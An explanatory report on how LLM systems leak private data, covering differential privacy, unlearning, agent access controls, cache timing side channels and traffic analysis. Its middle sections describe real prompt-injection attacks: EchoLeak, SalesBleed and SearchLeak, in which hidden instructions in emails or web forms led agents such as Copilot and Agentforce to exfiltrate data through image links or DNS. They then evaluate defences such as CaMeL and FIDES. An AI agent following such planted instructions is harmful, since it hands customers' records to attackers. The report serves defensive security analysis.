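Training with differential privacy greatly reduced VaultGemma's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 1B scored 61.0%. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), a post introducing the model, compares its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

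According to its developers, VaultGemma essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence. This probably explains much of its drop in trivia performance, because differential privacy can't distinguish an obscure but useful fact from somebody's secret.

Google doesn't seem to have released a successor. *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention*, Google Research's list of its posts, mentions none between December 2025 and October 2026. In June 2026 Amer Sinha gave a conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, about using the software behind VaultGemma to fine-tune models on companies' own data. That is closer to what a bank would do, but it protects only the fine-tuning data and doesn't erase anything the model memorised earlier.

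### When a secret appears more than once

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence separately. If a secret occurs in several sequences, the limits combine, and ε grows in proportion to their number. With ε = 2 per sequence, and leaving δ aside, the limits are:

| Sequences that contain the secret | Largest change in likelihood | Most that an attacker can learn, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
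| 1 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| 2 | 55 times | 36% |
| 3 | 403 times | 80% |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | over 99.9% |

Seven is a realistic number because VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. The actual leak may be far smaller than these limits, as the memorisation test suggests. Similarly, Noor and colleagues' tests with 50 repetitions were encouraging, but ε = 5 per example guarantees almost nothing for a value that appears 50 times.

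A limit that applies to each email therefore poorly protects a customer who has sent a bank 40 emails. The bank can instead treat everything from one customer as a single record and clip its combined gradient. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting whole users this way where it is clear whose data is whose. This usually reduces accuracy more, because the limit that applied to one email now applies to a customer's whole history. It also doesn't protect a secret that many customers mention, such as the name of a clerk whom they all accuse of fraud.

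### Cheaper measures

*Deduplication*, the removal of repeated text, costs little and reduces a main cause of memorisation. For example, a bank can delete the quoted text in email chains. But a phone number that a customer gives in twelve different emails stays in the data twelve times, because the emails are not duplicates of each other.

Software can also find personal data and replace it with placeholders. If 50,000 emails contain 200,000 personal details and the software finds 99% of them, 2,000 remain. Names are particularly hard to find because they follow no fixed format. An email from "the only vet in the village" may identify its writer without containing a name.

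An output filter checks answers for sensitive data before anyone sees them. If it looks only for exact matches, it will miss an account number written out in words. A filter can also reveal data, because if it blocks one account number and lets similar ones through, an attacker learns which one is real.

*Unlearning* means trying to remove specific data from a finished model, usually by training it further. Retraining the model without the data is the only sure way to remove it, but unlearning takes much less computation. Szep and colleagues found that both unlearning and training the model to prefer answers without personal data gave more consistent results than differential privacy.

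Data that unlearning seems to have removed can come back, though. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that unlearned models kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. Unlearning changes the weights only slightly, to preserve the model's other abilities, and rounding can reverse changes that small.

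The testing method can also mislead testers. Szep and colleagues combined differential privacy with training against personal data. Their model revealed no names when it always picked the most likely token, but it still revealed names when it picked tokens at random and had 32 attempts. A bank that promises to delete a customer's data shouldn't treat one answer that doesn't reveal the data as proof that the model no longer retains it.

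These cheaper measures lower the risk, but none of them puts a limit on it.

### Keeping secrets out of training

The simplest protection is to leave secrets out of the training data. A bank's assistant doesn't need to memorise balances, which may change every day. It can look up the current balance when a logged-in customer asks, under access rules that ordinary software enforces. If the customer closes the account, the bank can delete the record from its database without changing the model. Staff can teach the assistant the bank's tone and procedures by writing example conversations with invented customers.

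Keeping a record out of training is as good as a proof that the model hasn't memorised it, because a model can't memorise a record it never received. The bank has to make sure the record stays out, including from stored conversations that somebody might later use to train a new version. It also can't rule out that data leaked onto the web years ago reached the developer's training set. The assistant can still disclose a record that it reads while answering a question.

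## How do AI agents leak data they are allowed to read, and what prevents it?

An assistant that has memorised nothing about a bank's customers can still show their records to the wrong person, even without an attacker, because it has to read records to do its job. Suppose the bank's branch staff use an assistant that searches all internal documents through a single account. That account can open everything, including complaint files, fraud investigations and salary lists. A cashier asks what the bank knows about a customer, and the assistant finds a confidential fraud report and summarises it. The cashier's own login would not have opened that report, but the search software checked only the assistant's access rights.

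### Whose permissions count

The bank could write in the system prompt that cashiers must not see fraud reports. Access would then depend on the model's judgement. If the model withheld the information in 99.9% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, somebody who tried 1,000 differently worded questions would have a 63% chance of obtaining the information. The model would also have to infer who may see which records, although the bank's software already holds exact lists.

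A safer design checks permissions at retrieval, using the rights of the person asking. Software passes the cashier's identity to the search index, which drops every document the cashier can't open and ranks the rest. The model never receives the fraud report, so no question can extract it. The identity has to come from the login, because anybody can type "I'm the head of fraud" into a chat. An engineer can prove that this check works for every question, as long as all searches go through it and the permission lists are right.

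Access lists are often the weak point. A search index may keep its own copy of them, and if it updates that copy only at night, an employee who leaves the fraud team in the morning can still search the team's files all day. Somebody may also have shared a salary file with the whole company by mistake years ago. Nobody noticed because nobody knew where to look, but an assistant that searches everything will find it.

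Text that the assistant writes needs permissions too. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proposes labelling each piece of data with a list of the people who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one file and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both.

These checks stop people from reading more than they should. They don't help when an assistant working for someone entitled to the data reads text that a stranger wrote.

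### Instructions hidden in data

In indirect prompt injection, a stranger's text contains instructions, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview.

David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, thinks the common comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. A language model, however, receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to treat it that way, but the mark is just more text in the same sequence.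 David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a *confused deputy* is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights on their behalf. For example, a stranger can't open a bank's account records but can email an assistant that has access to them.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

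- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker can influence.
- It can send information to the outside world.

The bank's assistant meets all three conditions. It opens account records, reads incoming emails and writes replies. Data can also leave in less obvious ways, such as through links and images. For example, an answer can contain an image hosted on an attacker's server, with a customer's balance in the image's web address. A program that displays the answer sends the balance to that server when it loads the image. The reference line of a refund can also carry an account number.

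### EchoLeak and SalesBleed

Researchers at the security firm Aim Security demonstrated such a theft in 2025 with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's emails, files and chats. In the attack, which they named EchoLeak, an outsider sent the victim an email containing instructions for Copilot. Copilot later read the email, retrieved other private data and put it into the address of an image. Outlook or Teams loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out without anyone clicking anything.

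According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections and its program for removing suspicious links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft web domain that the security settings allowed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers and knew of no attack on a customer. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

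*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how researchers at Zenity Labs got Agentforce, a set of AI agents sold by Salesforce, to leak data from a company's customer records. Many Salesforce clients have a website form where anybody can send an enquiry, and the text goes straight into those records. Without logging in to the victim's system, the researchers put hidden instructions into the form. When an agent later processed the enquiry, it looked up company names and deal sizes and sent them out through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. This bypassed Salesforce's control on links to untrusted sites.

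Zenity reported the flaws, which it calls SalesBleed, in June. Salesforce finished closing the bypass on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September. A bank's online complaints form would give attackers the same kind of opening.

Salesforce blocked the route the data left by, which Willison says is how vendors usually fix these flaws. Such a fix is quick and does little harm to the product, but an agent that still reads strangers' text and opens sensitive records is exposed again once somebody finds another route. In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak, Microsoft had to patch Copilot against SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis had discovered. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*, SearchLeak chained three flaws that could do little harm separately, and the victim had to click a link. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak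 Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) lists emails and authentication codes among the data at risk.

Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing tools to attack AI agents.

### Training and filters

Training models to ignore instructions in the material they read helps. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models from different families on an extended version of AgentDojo. In this benchmark, agents do office, travel, banking and chat tasks while reading material that contains planted attacks. With no protection around the models, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded. At that rate, if attempts were independent, five emails would give an attacker an even chance of success.

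Other defences change the input, using a program to remove suspicious passages, mark outside text as data or repeat the user's request after that text. Costa and colleagues tested a *tool filter*, in which the model selects the tools the task needs at the start and loses access to the others. Against an agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 152 attacks succeeded without the filter and 20 with it.

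Attackers who adapt their wording have defeated many published filters, and David C warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Willison points out that catching 95% of attacks counts as failure in web security. Training and filters therefore lower the risk but don't put an upper limit on it. They also make attackers try more often, and failed attempts leave traces. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal someone who is still refining an attack.

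### Removing a condition

A theft needs all three of Willison's conditions, so the bank can prevent it by reliably removing one. David C favours giving a model no more rights than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X. A model that reads a stranger's email could then tell the stranger the opening hours or register a complaint, because any stranger may request either. A separate model that never sees incoming email could answer customers' questions about their accounts.

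This rule applies least privilege to the author of the text, and ordinary access controls can enforce it. But it also prevents the bank's assistant from using evidence in emails to settle disputes, which is partly why the bank wanted the assistant to read them.

### How CaMeL would handle a refund

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a way round this called CaMeL, a design that lets an agent use untrusted text but limits what the text can make it do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design's parts in detail. Suppose a logged-in customer writes that a shop charged them twice and that the shop has emailed the bank to confirm this. The customer wants a refund and a confirmation by email.

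1. A *planner* model receives the customer's message and a list of tools, but no emails or records. It writes a short program: fetch the shop's email, find the reference number of the duplicate charge, refund that charge, and write to the customer's registered address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the email came from and who may read it.
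3. A second, *quarantined* model reads the email. It has no tools and can only return a value of the type that the program specifies, in this case a reference number.
4. The interpreter stores the number without showing it to the planner. The number keeps the email's labels.
5. Before every action, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a few lines of code that allow or refuse the action according to the labels. It allows the confirmation, because the address comes from the bank's records and the customer may read the text.

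Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's last 50 transactions to an outside address. The planner never receives the instruction, so the program has no step that sends the transactions there. The quarantined model reads the instruction but can't send anything.

The refund is harder because its reference number came from an email. Under a strict policy that allows only trusted numbers, the interpreter would block it. The bank could show the customer a list of recent charges and let them pick the duplicate. That choice counts as trusted because CaMeL assumes the user is honest. A bank can't assume this of every customer, so it would still need its refund limits.

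### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main property *control-flow integrity*. Text that the agent reads can't add an action to the plan. The policies also limit where labelled data may go. Both protections depend on correct labels, suitable policies and an interpreter without bugs.

A hostile email can still make the quarantined model return the wrong charge or a false summary. It can also affect which branch of a plan runs. For example, if the plan is to freeze a card when the email reports it stolen, a stranger can trigger the freeze by sending such an email. The planner may also misinterpret a legitimate request.

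CaMeL has no formal proof, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in how it tracks secret and untrusted data. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes", changes it to "no" if the customer's balance is below £10,000, and sends an email if the flag is still "yes". CaMeL marks the flag as secret only when it runs the change. If the change doesn't run, the flag stays public and the email goes out, which tells the recipient that the customer has at least £10,000. An attacker can't write the plan, so they could exploit this gap only if the planner happened to produce a program like this one. In another gap, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the value count as trusted. CaMeL therefore provides weaker assurance than the proof that no refund exceeds £50.

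### FIDES and the one-word answer

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, also uses *information-flow control*, a decades-old method of labelling data and checking the labels before the data reach a sensitive place. Its labels record whether data are trusted and who may read them. In its basic form, FIDES lets the agent take an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and send data only if every recipient is allowed to read them.

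CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, while the planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time and reads the results of earlier steps. FIDES hides a result from the planner only if including it would make the planner's context less trusted. The planner then gets a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the hidden result.

Some tasks require information from the hidden text. For example, the assistant may need to know whether an email asks for a replacement card. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer only "yes" or "no" and then show the answer to the planner. The answer is too short to carry an instruction, but the email's sender can still control which one the model gives. A bank could use the answer to decide whether to open a form for a new card, but using it to decide whether to post the card to a new address would be risky.

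Costa and colleagues prove that tracking labels in this way can prevent secret data from flowing directly to outsiders. The proof doesn't cover what people can infer from the agent's behaviour or from clues such as response times. For example, if the assistant sends a reminder only to customers who are overdrawn, anyone who sees the reminder can infer that the customer is overdrawn.

### Security against completed tasks

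In Costa and colleagues' tests, no attack broke FIDES's policies when they were turned on. But the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave FIDES an advantage, because a bank wouldn't have a list of the fields that attacks will use.

The policies also stopped many legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them. The CaMeL figures come from Garby and colleagues, who reran CaMeL and also tested their own agent, Randori.

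| Agent and model | Without policies | With policies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | – | 75.0% |

The results for the two models aren't directly comparable, and with only 16 tasks the uncertainty is large, about 19 percentage points either way for Randori. But the simple agent's fall from 98.8% to 37.5% is far too big to be chance. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, such as paying a bill, but the policies forbid the payment once the agent has read the file. Costa and colleagues count 44% of the banking tasks as requiring the agent to choose its actions based on what it has read, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

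Even without policies, CaMeL let through one attack in 240 completed runs with GPT-5.2, because its planner decides what to do before the system reads any hostile text. Garby and colleagues calculate that, for this reason alone, the attack fails in about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack. If a customer asks for a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment for an attacker to redirect. Policies matter for the remaining third, where the customer's request involves an action that the attacker also wants.

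CaMeL with policies completed 49 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks in Nikolaou and colleagues' test, which used Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 29 in *SecureClaw* (2026), where it also blocked all 629 attacks. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59 tasks but didn't block every attack. Costa and colleagues' simple agent, which had no protection, completed about 79.

Keeping the models apart also takes computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, a design based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES added 29.6 times the tokens, because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

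### Later designs

Randori addresses both the gaps in CaMeL's tracking and the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to show that their interpreter never loses a label, even when a model writes the program. The agent first practises its plan on an invented bank, where mistakes do no harm and no hostile text can reach it. The plan can also *endorse* particular data, declaring in advance that the agent may use them despite their source. For instance, if a customer asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan can endorse the amount on the bill. Each endorsement appears in the program, where an auditor can review it.

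Endorsements let Randori complete more tasks, but they also let two attacks succeed in 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this, because a forged bill and a genuine one come from the same source. A bank would need a different check, such as asking the customer to confirm any new payee.

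Agents can also leak data when they give each other work, even if each one is protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. The first searched a database of job applicants, the second passed on a summary, and the third sent it to a colleague. The second agent handled the database text only as untrusted data, but it put the summary, which carried hidden instructions from the database, into its request to the third agent. The third agent trusted the whole request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. To prevent this, the researchers send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On the benchmark, protecting each agent individually reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the separate channels reduced it to zero.

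CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before it runs. It translates the plan into a diagram of all the paths it could take and uses a *model checker*, a program that searches every path for a rule violation. A bank could require that the assistant look up the fee policy before making any refund, or that every complaint it opens eventually go to a member of staff. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as an example and tries again. CaMeLoT can't settle rules that depend on facts not yet known, such as who has access to a file when it is sent, so CaMeL still has to check those while the plan runs.

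### Do such designs restrict agents too much?

Critics of restrictive designs can point out that people want agents because they handle requests nobody planned for. Supporters admit that these designs limit what agents can do. The Record notes that the rule about dropping a model's rights would, by its author's account, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) recommends a paper describing designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and the paper's 11 authors consider this a good trade-off.

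Better models can recover much of the usefulness lost when the planner writes bad plans, but they help less when the policies forbid a task. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their protocol tended to reduce usefulness less as models became more capable, and only modestly for the strongest ones. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a model that reasons before it answers. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, however, CaMeL with policies completed 37.5% of tasks with each of the two models they tried, and better planning cannot get around a rule against using untrusted data for payments.

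Policies are also a burden because someone has to label the data and write the rules. If the rules are too strict, the system will keep asking users for permission, which they may give out of habit.

This burden looks manageable for a bank. Its assistant has only a few tools, and engineers can write the policies once for all customers. CaMeL has only five policies for the actions in AgentDojo's banking tasks. The bank also loses little if its assistant refuses to follow instructions in emailed documents, since following them is what an attacker would want it to do.

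The complaint is more serious for people who assemble their own assistants from other companies' tools, because they have no engineers to write policies and a new tool may add the one missing condition for a leak. Willison advises them never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

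## What can leak from the servers and networks that run a model?

Policies can stop a bank's assistant from emailing a customer's records to a stranger, but the records still leave the bank whenever the assistant uses them. The bank rents its model, so every prompt goes to the provider's servers and passes through other companies' equipment on the way. If a customer asks in the bank's app why a payment to a debt adviser failed, that question takes the same route.

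| Where the question is | Who could read it | Who could see only sizes or times |
|---|---|---|
| Between the phone and the bank | Anyone who controls the phone | The Wi-Fi owner and the internet company |
| On the bank's servers, which add the system prompt and account records | The bank's engineers | – |
| Between the bank and the provider | A reseller, if the bank uses one | Network companies |
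| On the provider's GPU server | The provider's engineers, and perhaps the cloud company that owns the machine | Other customers of the provider |
| In the provider's stored logs | Staff who investigate abuse, courts and thieves | – |

The answer takes the same route back. *Transport Layer Security* (TLS), the encryption that websites use, protects text while it travels from one machine to the next. A machine must decrypt the text before working with it, so the provider has the question and the account records in readable form.

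### Answers that reach the wrong customer

In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats. ChatGPT's users shared a set of open connections to a cache. If the software cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and went to the next user. cside's *AI API security* (2026) says that a server change on 20 March caused a spike in cancelled requests. OpenAI told about 1.2% of paying subscribers that another user might have seen their name, billing address and last four card digits. It then added a check that cached data belongs to the person requesting it.

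Asana, which makes software for planning work, had a similar leak in 2025. A bug in the connector that lets AI tools read Asana data could show one company's data to another. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the exposure lasted a month, until Asana found the bug on 4 June. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that the bug affected about 1,000 customers and put data including comments and uploaded files at risk.

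A third case, from the Claude outage of 5 June 2026, is unconfirmed. Some API users reported answers that seemed to belong to other customers. Anthropic recorded only "elevated errors", and cside, which sells browser security, calls its own reading an early interpretation. A faulty server can also make a model produce irrelevant text, as happened at Anthropic in August 2025, so an odd answer doesn't prove a leak. But cside describes a widely shared case in which one person's task appeared in a stranger's answer, which is harder to explain that way.

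None of these cases required an attacker. Providers reduce the risk by keeping customers' data apart, for instance by encrypting each customer's stored data with a different key, so that software that fetches the wrong record can't decrypt it. The bank can also put a random code in each prompt, tell the model to repeat it at the end of the answer, and discard any answer where the code is wrong or missing. This keeps the bank's customers from seeing a stranger's data, but the bank's own data could still be sent to a stranger.

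### What stays in storage

Providers often keep prompts and answers, mainly to look for abuse. OpenAI's standard retention period for API customers has been up to 30 days, during which authorised staff can read conversations to investigate misuse. If the bank has 2,000 conversations a day, the provider would hold up to 60,000 of them at any time. A thief who copied the logs would get all of these, compared with 2,000 if the provider kept conversations for only one day.

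Some business customers can arrange *zero retention*, under which the provider doesn't store the text after answering. The customer usually can't verify this and has to rely on the provider's contractual promise. Zero retention also leaves the provider with less information for debugging faults.

A promise to delete data later is weaker, because a court can override it. In May 2025 the US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order exempted business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September, but in November the court ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

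Users can also publish conversations without realising it. In 2025 ChatGPT had an option that let search engines find a shared chat, and thousands of chats turned up on Google, some with personal details. OpenAI removed the option. In August *Forbes* reported that Google had also indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, because Grok's share button created public web pages.

A shared link can also expose private chats. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes a ChatGPT flaw that the security firm Parameter Labs found in October 2026. An attacker could create a shared chat containing a chart with hidden code. If a logged-in user opened the link, the code ran in their session and could send their private chats to the attacker. The researchers had tried this only on their own accounts. OpenAI fixed the flaw eight days after the report.

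Companies that resell access to models keep their own logs, which can also leak. In October 2026 Cybernews researchers found that 302.ai, which gives access to many companies' models, had left 17.6 million files exposed, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed malicious access. A zero-retention agreement with the model's developer would not have protected text that the reseller stored.

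### Fast answers that give away a prompt

Even if nobody can read the bank's prompts, another customer of the provider may be able to learn something about them from response times. Response times are then a *side channel*, a physical or timing trace that reveals information about data without giving direct access to it.

The KV cache, which holds a model's intermediate results for a prompt, takes a lot of computation to produce, so providers often keep it for a while after answering. If another prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses the results up to the first difference and starts its answer sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that common serving programs look up these results by the text, regardless of who sent it. A customer who gets an unusually fast first word can therefore infer that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

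Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account. They compared 250 response times for these repeated prompts with 250 for entirely new ones. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. An attacker's average precision in recognising cached prompts was mostly around 0.8, where 1 is perfect. At least five providers made changes after the team warned them.

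An attacker can use this method to confirm a guess about a prompt, but can't easily use it to read an unknown one. The team couldn't extract prompts word by word, because one extra matching token saves too little time to measure reliably and each guess is itself added to the cache. Form letters are more vulnerable. Suppose the bank sends the model a long standard letter about suspected fraud, with the customer's name near the top. An attacker who knows the letter can send it with different names. A letter with the wrong name matches the cached one only up to the name, while a letter with the right name matches all the way through and gets a noticeably faster answer.

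Giving each customer a separate cache closes this channel completely, provided the separation works. Gu and colleagues expected this to slow responses only slightly, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings, but later tests sometimes found large slowdowns. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3–8.9% for a model with 13 billion weights and by 8.3–38.9% for one with 70 billion. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports an increase of about 45% for a 14-billion-weight model under moderate load. The slowdown depends on how similar the requests are. In one set of chats, 25% of the cached text could be reused between users and 7% within one user's own requests, but in another the figures were 9% and 31%.

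Defences that share the cache selectively slow the system less. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) stays within 5–10% of the performance of full sharing. Yan and Zhang's system detects when someone tries many different continuations of the same text, then delays the answers so that fast ones look slow. The GPU still avoids repeating the work, but the first few guesses get through, so this reduces the risk without removing it.

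Resellers can undo a provider's separation between customers. In tests in late 2025, Fahey (*CacheProbe*, 2026) found no sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks when he called them directly. He did find sharing at all three when he went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, so the provider treated all OpenRouter users as one customer. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider accounts.

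Like OpenRouter, the bank gives all its customers access to the model through its own account. If a customer's message came straight after the system prompt, another customer could test whether somebody had recently sent the same message. The bank can prevent this for free by putting the logged-in customer's record before the message, so that two customers' prompts differ as soon as the shared system prompt ends.

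### What encrypted packets reveal

TLS hides the content of a message but not its length, because the encrypted text is as long as the original plus a constant. Chat services usually *stream* an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If the assistant writes "Your card is frozen", someone on the same Wi-Fi sees packets whose sizes correspond to words of four, four, two and six letters.

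In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from such lengths (*What Was Your Prompt?*). The model reconstructed 27% of answers and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that detects only whether a conversation is about a chosen topic, and that also works when several tokens are sent together. For the technical paper, also called *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to tell the two groups apart by the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. For 17 models, the best program scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic with the share of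 conversations about the topic that are flagged.

The paper also estimates how well the program would perform if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, it estimates that every flagged conversation would be about money laundering and that the program would find 5–20% of such conversations. The dataset is too small to establish this. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had set off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900. That rate would produce two or three false alarms per 10,000 innocent conversations, compared with at most 0.2 correct hits on average, so more than nine in ten flagged conversations could be innocent. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the results conservatively. But their attack improved with more training data, which a government or an internet company could easily collect.

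They tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, which resisted them more than most models did:

| Defence | Attack's score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text of varying length to each packet | 97.5% → 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Insert fake packets at random moments | 98.1% → 93.3% | Typically 2–3 times the traffic |

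OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or didn't reply. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral used random padding, and Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to matter in practice.

The 92.9% score came from a test in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. When the topic is rare, an attacker needs a far lower rate of false alarms. Before the fixes, the attack scored 90.1% against Microsoft's GPT-4o service, yet the paper estimates that if one in 10,000 conversations were about money laundering, about 99 in 100 flagged conversations would have been about something else. Microsoft's judgement is therefore plausible for a single question, though an observer who watches the same customer for months has more evidence.

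Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, show that packets reveal more than topics. Their program was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models was answering, and 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of request a user had made. For teams of agents, it recognised the type of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. These were laboratory tests with small models and only ten prompts for each kind of request, and the program chose from a list of possible answers it knew in advance.

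The bank can avoid most of this by padding each complete answer to a standard size and sending it all at once instead of streaming it. An observer then learns little except how long the model took. At 50 tokens a second, a customer would wait four seconds for a 200-token answer instead of seeing the first words almost at once. That delay seems reasonable for questions about debt or fraud, and the assistant can still stream answers about opening hours.

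### Hardware that keeps its operator out

Padding and separate caches don't stop the provider's own staff from reading prompts. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this with a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that shields data from the machine's operator and can prove which software it runs. A request goes through these steps:

1. The processor sets aside an area that the rest of the machine can't read. It encrypts everything this area writes to memory, with a key that never leaves the chip.
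2. When the software in the area starts, the hardware computes its hash, or fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the hash, together with a new public key for the area, using a secret key that belongs to that chip. This signed statement is called an *attestation*.
4. The user's device checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash is on a list of approved programs.
5. If both are right, the device encrypts the prompt so that only this area can decrypt it.
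6. The model runs inside the area and returns an encrypted answer, and the software discards the prompt.

The device must check the software before it sends any data. But an attestation, like a signature on a model file, proves only which program is running. An approved program that writes prompts to a log will still have a valid attestation, so somebody has to inspect the program itself.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models for features on Pixel phones.

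| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own server chips | AMD processors and Google's TPUs |
| Check by the device | Sends data only to servers whose software is in a public log | Connects only after attestation |
| Hiding who is asking | A relay run by another company | Relays that hide the user's internet address |
| Outside inspection | Apple publishes the software of each release for researchers | The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system before launch |

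Apple's approach lets outsiders check more, because researchers can examine each new version, whereas a review covers the system as it was at the time. NCC Group did find a timing side channel in Google's relay that might help to identify a user. Google considered the risk low because many people use the relay at once.

The bank can't put its own assistant on either service, but it can rent NVIDIA GPUs that support confidential computing. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model requests on NVIDIA's H100, and almost none for the largest model and long texts. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, so it matters less for a large model, which spends most of its time computing. These figures don't apply to Apple's or Google's hardware.

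### A probe on the memory

In autumn 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on processors that encrypt data in memory. Battering RAM used a $50 circuit board between the processor and its memory to bypass protections from Intel and AMD. WireTap read the traffic to the memory and recovered an Intel chip's attestation key. TEE.fail did this with the newer DDR5 memory for under $1,000 and worked against current designs from both makers. WireTap and TEE.fail work because the processor always encrypts the same value at the same memory address the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them.

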